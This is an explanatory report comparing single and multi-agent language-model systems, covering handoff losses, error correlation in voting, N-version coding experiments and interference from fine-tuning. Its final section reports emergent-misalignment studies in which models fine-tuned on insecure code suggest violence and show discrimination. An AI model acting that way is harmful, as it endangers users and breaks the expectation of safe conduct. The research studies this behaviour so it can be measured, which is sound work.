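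Cognition had less success with letting a small model, SWE-1.5, ask a stronger one for help. SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when to ask and what to ask. Pairs of leading models from different companies did better, because each could hand over the sub-tasks that the other did best. Cognition also runs a manager that divides large jobs among several copies of Devin, which stretches the rule of one writer because the copies work in parallel on separate machines. Like Cognition, Anthropic treats one agent as a starting point but allows exceptions. According to the blog gu-log, Anthropic's guidance lists three situations in which several agents outperform one: irrelevant material clutters the context, work can proceed in parallel, or a task needs specialisation.

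### What a message cannot add

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the argument about lost context into a theorem. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $C$ the full context available to a single agent, including its earlier reasoning. In a team, the agent that gives the answer sees only messages, $M=g(C)$, which other agents produce from that context. A standard result called the data-processing inequality then gives

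$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad P_e(C)\le P_e(M)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $P_e$ is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve with the given text. Someone who has the whole contract can write the same summary the contract reader would have written, and then make whatever decision the summary's recipient would have made. They can therefore always do at least as well as the recipient, and they can do better if the summary left out something useful.

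In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove that no network of agents can have a lower expected loss than a single ideal decision maker who sees all the same evidence. Each agent in the network may receive messages from earlier agents as well as evidence of its own, such as a search result. By this standard, running a program's tests can improve a decision because the result is new evidence, but rereading the transcript can't. If every agent starts from the same evidence, designing the best team within a limit on message length amounts to choosing the best summary of that evidence.

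Ao and colleagues also give a formula for what a summary loses. Suppose that half of the company's contracts leave an ideal reader 90% sure that a deadline is in March rather than April, and the other half leave it 50% sure. The contract reader reports "probably March" every time, so the next agent can only be 70% sure of each. Under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the stated probabilities, the expected loss rises by the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities:

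$$0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$$

The lost detail also makes it harder to decide when to ask a person. Ao and colleagues prove that the best rule is to ask whenever the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the loss from asking. Suppose a wrong date counts as a loss of 1, and asking a person, who is always right, counts as a loss of 0.2. With the full contracts, the assistant would ask only about the uncertain half, and its average loss would be 0.15 per contract, including errors on the other half. With the summary, every contract has a 30% chance of error, so the assistant would have to ask about all of them, for a loss of 0.2 each.

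In an experiment on 200 four-option exam questions, the small model GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell to 41.2% in a relay of two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is no better than guessing. When the three-agent relay passed on probabilities for the answers, it scored 75.2%, so about two thirds of its loss came from the form of the messages. On a separate set of questions about invented facts, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. Because the five-agent relay lost almost all the useful information in the questions, the experiment shows how bad handoffs can be, but not how much accuracy is lost in a typical one.

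### The assumption of perfect use

Tran and Kiela's theorem assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly, and Ao and colleagues' theorem assumes a central decision maker with no limit on what it can take in. Anchan and Sen (2026) explain in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that, for a working agent, this means accuracy at each step must not depend on how much text the agent already holds. Real models fall short of this because they tend to make more mistakes as their context grows.

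The condition is a strong one. A model's written reasoning is derived from the question, its existing knowledge and chance, so by the same inequality it can't add information about the answer. An ideal reader would therefore gain nothing from thinking step by step, but in Tran and Kiela's experiment, the single agents' average accuracy rose from 29.0% with 100 tokens of thinking to 42.7% with 5,000. A second agent that rereads the same evidence might help for the same reason that more thinking does. The theorems can't show whether a given amount of thinking works better in one agent or divided among several, so this has to be tested.

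### The test with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela compared single agents and teams on questions that require a chain of several facts. They used two test sets, FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue, and four models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. All of these are now old models. The single agent could spend the whole budget of thinking tokens in one call, while each team had to divide the same budget among its workers. There were five team designs:

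- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, and workers solve them in order.
- **Parallel subtasks:** workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, then criticise each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge chooses one answer.

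In the first four designs, a final agent combines the results or picks an answer. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across the four models and two test sets.

| Design | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Single agent, prompted to think longer | 33.7 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
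| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the best average at every budget except the smallest, where Tran and Kiela say neither kind of system reasons usefully. Its lead was clearest at 1,000 tokens, where a single agent scored highest in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. At 10,000 tokens, a team scored highest in five of the eight, including all four on FRAMES. Most of these leads were small, and because there were five team designs and only two single-agent versions, a team had more chances to come first by luck.

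The teams also used more of the larger budgets. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and got 26.3% right. The parallel-roles team used 4,850, nearly four times as many, and got 27.1% right. Equal limits therefore don't ensure equal token use.

Unequal token use matters most for Gemini, where the teams had their largest leads. On FRAMES with a limit of 100 tokens, the sequential team using Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4%, against 36.8% for the single agent. But Google's interface does not strictly enforce the thinking limit, and it reported an average of 281 thinking tokens for the team and 84 for the single agent. The reported counts are also unreliable. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the interface reported 1,687 for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on MuSiQue, but the agent's visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens long.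 Tran and Kiela also found that a single agent's visible reasoning stopped growing well below the limit, while a team produced more because it made several calls.

They therefore tried a prompt that asked the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering. On MuSiQue, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, this raised its score from 41.9% to 45.5%, against 47.0% for debate. More thinking seems to explain much of debate's lead, but perhaps not all of it. At 10,000 tokens, the published 95% interval for debate lies entirely above the intervals for both single-agent versions, which contradicts Tran and Kiela's summary that a single agent was best or statistically tied at every budget above the smallest. However, debate's interval of 46.1% to 47.7% excludes its own score of 45.8%, so the published intervals need checking.

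The Gemini interface can't explain every case in which a team outscored the single agent either. With the DeepSeek model on FRAMES and a limit of 100 thinking tokens, a team of agents working in parallel roles scored 42.7% and the single agent scored 36.5%. Both used an average of 100 thinking tokens. The limit didn't cover prompts and answers, so the team probably got some extra computation from the text its workers wrote for the final agent.

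The experiment also tests the theorem less strictly than it appears to, because every worker and the final agent in the sequential design received the original question along with the earlier outputs. The handoffs therefore lost the workers' unshared reasoning, which may be why this team fell only a few points behind, while the performance of Ao and colleagues' relays collapsed. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in Qwen3's reasoning with random ones, the sequential team outscored the single agent, 22.5% to 20.0%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

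The two designs often failed on different questions. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The single agent stayed closer to the wording of the question. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the answer and sometimes misled it. Picking the correct answer whenever either design found it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent.

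### Five stages at 95%

Another common objection to dividing a task is that errors multiply. If a pipeline has five stages, each succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent and nothing repairs them, the whole pipeline succeeds with probability

$$0.95^5\approx0.77$$

With ten stages, the success rate falls to 60%. The same multiplication applies to a single agent that has to get five steps right, and Anchan and Sen use it for both designs. The designs differ in how reliable each step is and how many runs fail because of each handoff. If each of the four handoffs between stages loses 2% of otherwise successful runs, the pipeline's success rate falls from 77% to 71%. An agent that keeps everything in one context avoids that loss, and it may also notice at the fourth step that it misread something at the first.

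Advocates of modular systems reply that boundaries between stages are good places for checks. Suppose a verifier after each stage repairs 80% of that stage's errors and never spoils correct work. Each stage's failure rate then falls from 5% to 1%, and all five stages succeed about 95% of the time. A single agent can also run checks, but separate stages give a verifier a defined output to examine before anyone relies on it.

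A verifier helps less if it tends to miss the same errors that the stage makes. Anchan and Sen account for this by multiplying the share of errors a verifier catches by $1-\rho_{gv}$, where $\rho_{gv}$ measures how far its failures depend on those of the component it checks. If $\rho_{gv}$ is 0.5, the verifier in the example catches only 40% of errors, and the pipeline succeeds about 86% of the time. If the verifier fails in exactly the same cases as the stages it checks, the pipeline succeeds 77% of the time, as it does without a verifier. Checking a date against a bank record that gives the month in words would avoid this problem, because the record doesn't depend on how the model reads dates.

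## The case for several different systems that check one another

Supporters of the third position want whole systems to be as independent of one another as the bank record is of the date reader. They care less about whether the parts specialise than about whether those parts make errors on different inputs. Under this design, the small company would give each contract to three models from different developers and use the deadline that at least two of them report.

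### What a majority vote gains

The usual argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that the members of a jury are all equally likely to be right, that each is right more than half the time, and that they err independently. A majority is then more reliable than a single member, and its chance of error falls towards zero as the jury grows. If each model misreads a tenth of the contracts, a majority of three is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

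$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

The theorem also shows that majority voting makes errors more likely when each model is wrong more than half the time. If each model were wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong 65% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Anchan and Sen work out what happens when the models share a cause of error, such as a misleading document in all their training data. With probability $\rho$, the common cause gives every model the same outcome, right or wrong. Otherwise they err independently. If each has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, two models both err with probability $\rho\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\varepsilon^2$. That exceeds the independent figure, $\varepsilon^2$, by $\rho\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Dividing by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, the variance of one model's right-or-wrong record, leaves $\rho$, so $\rho$ is also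 the pairwise error correlation. With $\rho=0.5$, the majority of three is wrong with probability

$$0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.028=0.064$$

Adding voters shrinks only the second term, because all voters give the same answer when the common cause acts. The vote's error rate therefore never falls below $\rho\varepsilon$, which is 5% here.

That floor depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose instead that nine contracts in eleven are so clear that no model misreads them, and that each model independently misreads 55% of the rest. The average error rate is still 10% and $\rho$ is still 0.5, but voting gives very different results.

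| Voters | Independent errors | Common cause, ρ = 0.5 | Hard contracts, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 5.0% | 18.2% |

In the last column, voting makes things worse, because a large enough jury is wrong about every hard contract. Anchan and Sen prove that for these values of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ the long-run error can't exceed 22%, whatever the source of the correlation. They count every wrong answer as a vote for the same mistake. If the wrong answers are different dates, the right date can win with less than half the votes.

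*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) assumes that each model's errors come partly from a shared difficulty that varies smoothly from question to question. For models with a 10% error rate and a pairwise correlation of about 0.25, this gives an error floor of 3.5%, compared with a common-cause floor of 2.5% at the same correlation. The paper also proves that if errors on true-or-false questions are independent, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. Choosing a less accurate model because it is different therefore makes sense only if errors are correlated.

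When the systems report numbers, the company can average them instead of voting. Let each of $N$ estimates have error variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the errors contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, so the average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\rho\sigma^2$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. If three estimates of a travel cost each have a typical error of £10, their average has a typical error of £5.80 when the errors are independent and £8.20 when $\rho=0.5$. When $\rho=0.5$, adding more estimates cannot bring the typical error below about £7.10. This floor depends only on the variance and the pairwise correlation, provided they are the same for all the estimates. However, it covers only scatter. If every estimate leaves out the £20 baggage fee, the omission also makes the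 average £20 too low.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers tested the idea long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) described systems already in use that ran two programs and compared their outputs. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between the outputs disconnected the slat and flap control system, and the crew followed backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

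This kind of comparison also depends on the systems making independent errors. If two contract readers make independent errors on 10% of contracts each, they disagree about 18%, which a person can then check, and are both wrong about 1%. If a common cause gives their errors a correlation of $\rho=0.5$, they disagree about only 9% and are both wrong about 5.5%. The correlated pair looks more reliable because it disagrees less often, but it lets through over five times as many errors.

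Knight and Leveson wanted to know whether programs written independently would also fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

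Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. That mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson had already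 corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, so they blamed gaps in the students' mathematics. They limited their conclusion to this problem, and wrote that voting may still help, but less than it would if the programs failed independently.

### Hard inputs and different methods

A model that Eckhardt and Lee (1985) published the year before shows how programs written in complete isolation can still fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. For a given input, the teams' failures are independent. Over all inputs, the chance that two programs both fail is the average of $\theta^2$:

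$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, as with the hard contracts in the table above, so failures would be independent only if all inputs were equally hard. Keeping teams separate prevents copying, but it doesn't make a difficult geometry problem any easier.

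Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that must use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for another. If methods A and B have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the chance of a joint failure becomes

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Two programs built by different methods can both be wrong less often than if their errors were independent, because the covariance between their error rates can be negative. Suppose half the company's contracts are poor scans and half are very long. Reader A misreads 18% of the scans and 2% of the long contracts, and reader B does the reverse, so each averages 10%. Two readers of type A are both wrong about 1.64% of contracts. One reader of each type is wrong about 0.36%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

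This is the best theoretical support for the third position, but a designer has to know which methods are likely to fail on different inputs. For some systems that fail only when every version fails, Littlewood and Miller derive the best way to distribute methods among the versions. For a two-out-of-three vote, they find no simple rule except under conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

Testing for independence also takes many trials. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two agents each make one error in a thousand payments, and their errors are independent, both will get the same payment wrong about once in a million. A trial of ten thousand payments would probably contain no joint errors even if the true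 rate were ten times higher.

### The experiment with coding agents

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and two groups repeated this kind of test in 2026. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools running a total of 23 models, including several of the leading models of early 2026. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

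More than half of these programs, 27 in all, never failed. The others failed together much more often than expected, with at least two failing on 429 inputs rather than 115. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs came from different tools. Most of the faults concerned the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the triangle has an obtuse angle, and changing the programming language does not correct that mistake.

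Ron and colleagues nevertheless call the results strong evidence that voting is useful. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times, so voting improved only modestly on a typical program. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed about 0.3 times in a million. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad system but poorly against a mistake that many systems share. Using only OpenAI's Codex would have worked better still, because none of its 11 accepted programs failed, but nobody could have known this before the tests.

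The earlier experiment used a single problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models, none of them among the largest. The researchers varied the model, the programming language and the prompt style, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. A single program passed every test for a problem in 88% of cases, and a vote among five programs did so in 91%.

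They also calculated how much voting would have gained if failures had been independent, and what share of that gain it actually achieved.

| Programs that vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Using different models clearly helped, using different languages helped a little, and using different prompts hardly mattered. This is evidence against relying on "lawyer" and "accountant" prompts to catch errors that come from the weights. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. The baseline treats all ordinary tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee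 described and would remain even if the models had nothing in common. That effect can't explain why programs from one model did worse together than programs from several.

Different symptoms could also have the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most contained the same mistake. They used the overall dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on its layout. But on another problem, 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time came from four models, and the strongest models didn't make that mistake.

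No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the best pair. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to correlated failures, but unequal accuracy can produce the same result. If three models err independently, one 2% of the time and the other two 20% of the time each, their majority vote is wrong 4.6% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the best one. A company with one clearly superior model may do better to use the others to raise objections than to give them equal votes.

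### Repeated attempts on longer tasks

Defenders of teams often cite a theorem from *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). Under this theorem, the advantage of several agents over one grows as tasks get longer and draw on more abilities. A task has $d$ steps (its depth), each needing $w$ abilities (its width). If an agent applies each ability correctly with probability $q$, it completes a step with probability $s=q^w$ and the whole task with probability $s^d$.

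The team has $N$ agents, which all attempt the same steps. A selector picks out the correct result with probability $r$ whenever at least one agent has it. The team's probability of success is

$$\left[r\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)\right]^d$$

The printed definition applies $r$ only once to the whole task, but as Anchan and Sen point out, the proofs apply it at every step. Tang and colleagues prove that the team's relative gain over the single agent increases with both depth and width if the team is better to begin with. The gain levels off at $(rN)^d-1$ as width grows, but increases without limit as depth grows.

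The mathematics is correct, but it describes repeated attempts in which every agent does all the work, so none is a specialist and nothing is lost in a handoff. It also assumes that the single agent doesn't get worse as its context fills up, which removes one of the main reasons to divide a long task. The formula assumes, too, that the agents err independently. The table shows what happens if their errors share a common cause, with a 90% chance of success at each step, three agents and a selector that is right 95% of the time.

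| Steps | One agent | Three independent agents | Three agents, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

The advantage nearly disappears when errors are correlated. Even when errors are independent, a relative gain that grows without limit can mean very little. At 100 steps, the team is about 200 times as likely to succeed as one agent but still fails 99.5% of the time. If the selector were right only 90% of the time, the team would do slightly worse than one agent at each step and fall further behind as the task got longer.

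The unlimited gain also requires a selection at every step. If the agents complete the task separately and the selector chooses once at the end, the team can never be more than $rN$ times as likely to succeed as one agent, however deep the task. The result also ignores the extra computation that the team uses. Anchan and Sen account for this by comparing a vote with one agent that may think for as long as all the voters together. With enough voters, the vote is more accurate only if its error floor is lower than the error that remains however long the single agent thinks. If the vote's floor is 5%, a single agent that could reduce its error to 4% by thinking longer would be the better choice.

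Tang and colleagues tested their theory with debates among three to five copies of Qwen-2.5-32B, an older open model, with another copy combining the results. On 900 arithmetic problems and 2,500 short writing tasks, the debates' advantage over a single agent grew as the tasks got deeper and wider, and depth mattered more. In the writing tasks, the debates and the single agent produced prose of almost the same quality, and the single agent scored lower mainly because it missed requirements such as a compulsory keyword. Such slips vary from one attempt to the next, so making several attempts can plausibly help.

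The experiments give less support to the assumption of independence. Tang and colleagues justify it by saying that each agent writes its final answer separately, but the agents share weights and have read one another's earlier answers. The single agent also had only one attempt, so the results don't separate the effect of debate from that of extra computation. Tang and colleagues leave dividing a large task into smaller ones to future work.

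## How one model carries an error from one kind of task to another

The case against a single general agent depends on its errors carrying over from one kind of task to another. If a model that misreads contracts still handles ledgers and bookings well, the small company loses little by using it for all three. But training a model on one task can damage its performance on another. The model can also apply one habit of reasoning to tasks that the habit doesn't suit, and a narrow change to its weights can alter what it does on unrelated subjects.

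### Training that helps one task and harms another

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, use the term "task-shift forgetting" for cases where a skill learned this way overwrites general knowledge the model already had. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, measured this in a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, comparing two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers of its own, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The table gives percentage accuracy on four kinds of task.

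| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0–83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, maths only | 84.4 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Supervised, all four in turn | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Supervised, all four mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Reinforcement, maths only | 85.6 | 42.5 | 33.0 | 15.6 |
| Reinforcement, all four in turn | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

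Supervised training on maths raised the maths score by 2.4 points but lowered the logic score by 16.0. Reinforcement learning on maths caused no such loss and raised the science score by 7.6 points. The mixed run also used supervised training, yet all four scores rose. This result matters most for the dispute over single models, because it shows that one set of weights could hold all four skills and that the heavy losses came from learning them one after another. Zhu and colleagues report an average relative drop of 23.1% when the model learned the supervised tasks in turn, but logic accounts for about three quarters of it.

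They attribute the difference to the size and direction of the weight changes. Reinforcement learning changed the weights less than a hundredth as much as supervised training did, and its changes for different tasks were almost exactly at right angles, so learning one task barely moved the model along the directions that mattered for another.

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) shows that training on one task can harm another even when the two tasks' gradients are nearly at right angles over the whole network. Ding, Xiong and Yang used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score was 66.49 after the maths stage, 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. Code lost only about two points and question answering lost nothing. In a separate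 run that trained all the domains together, the whole-network gradients for maths and question answering stayed nearly at right angles throughout.

Two tasks can look unrelated across a whole network but still conflict in part of it. Suppose a network has two weights, and training on maths pushes them by $(1,1)$ while training on question answering pushes them by $(-1,1)$. The inner product is $-1+1=0$, so the tasks look unrelated, but they push the first weight equally far in opposite directions. Ding and colleagues found local conflicts of this kind in individual modules and layers. Training on each task mostly changed different neurons, but the model relied on many of the same neurons when answering both maths and question-answering prompts, so a change made for one task could affect the other.

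Most of the lost maths skill was easy to recover. A short round of extra maths training brought the score back to 66.04, with little change elsewhere. Without more training, undoing a selected part of the question-answering update recovered 57% of the maths accuracy lost in that update.

Mixing tasks during training doesn't always prevent interference between them. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on maths and general chat. With mixed training, the model did worse than specialists trained on a single subject, and it trailed the maths specialist even when nine tenths of the data were maths. Training on the subjects in sequence caused a further problem, because the first subject limited what the model learned from the second. When maths came first,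 the final chat score was 9.6 points below the chat specialist's, whereas the opposite order left the maths score only 1.3 points below the maths specialist's.

Their remedy looks for conflicts inside each module. If the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two tasks have a negative inner product, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_i'=g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

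Compared with ordinary mixed training, this procedure raised the average score across maths, chat and instruction following by 4.3 points in one model family and 4.5 in another. At least some of the interference therefore came from how the models were trained, and the better procedure removed that part without dividing the model.

Training on one task can also improve performance on another. Ding and colleagues found that training on code improved maths, and that when both tasks changed the same neurons, they mostly changed them in the same direction. A company that trained separate code and maths specialists would avoid the conflict between maths and question answering, but it would lose this benefit.

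All these models have at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and interference seems to shrink as models grow. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of training on many languages, reports that pairs of languages that harmed each other in small models did so less in larger ones, while helpful pairs helped slightly more. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) attributes larger models' success on rare tasks partly to reduced interference between parameters. However, a large model can still lose skills after a great deal of narrow training. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that a model with seven billion parameters forgot much less than one with half a billion, but that fine-tuning on about 54 million sentences caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on 100,000 at every size.

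### The same reasoning habit on every task

Even if Wheeler and Jeunen are right that language models have only one mechanism for thinking, that mechanism can carry out different procedures, such as answering immediately or working through a problem step by step. The risk of carrying an error from one kind of task to another arises when a system uses the same procedure for all of them.

Long reasoning is the best-studied case. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a test that pushed a model to keep thinking. Accuracy rose at first, but then fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as the average length of its reasoning grew from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that prolonged reasoning lowered performance, especially on simple tasks.

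*When More Thinking Hurts* suggests a way to understand this pattern. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks "flip events", in which further reasoning changes the answer. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are already right, $h$ the share of wrong answers that more thinking corrects, and $k$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

$$(1-a)h-ak$$

Suppose more thinking corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. On hard contracts, where the model starts at 40% accuracy, accuracy rises by 10 points. On simple ledger entries, where it starts at 95%, accuracy falls by almost 4 points, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. The two effects balance when the model starts at 80%. The harm is smaller if the model rarely changes its answers to easy questions.

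*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tested more recent reasoning models, with both text and images, and again found that extra reasoning can make answers worse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then falls. It also reports that wrong answers often follow longer reasoning than right ones. That correlation is weak evidence of harm, since hard questions lead to both long reasoning and mistakes. Experiments that control the length are more convincing, though pushing a model to continue may hint that its answer was wrong.

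Long reasoning doesn't harm performance on every task. In Tran and Kiela's experiment on multi-step questions, raising the single agent's limit from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens hardly changed its average accuracy. When long reasoning does harm performance, the cause is a setting that the agent or a simple router could adjust for each task. The company could set its assistant to reason briefly about ledger entries and at length about contracts without buying a second model.

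### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues provide surprising evidence that a fault can spread from one kind of task to another. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The effect seemed to depend on the intention that the examples implied.

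The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. For each model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code by having both complete 240 unfinished sentences. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10.

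| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no misalignment found | no misalignment found |

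GPT-4o's score fell by 2.38. Overall, the effect grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters. Forgetting, by contrast, shrinks with size. A larger model may keep its tasks from overwriting one another and still generalize more broadly from a narrow set of examples.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size among eight open models, but their largest has 70 billion parameters, so they didn't test the range where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect most clearly. They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their measure is

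$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible rise, from 20% to 100%. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on ordinary tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. After training on insecure code, the average misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions was 0.00, but the measure for discrimination rose by 0.18. A developer who used only those eight questions would have missed the rise.

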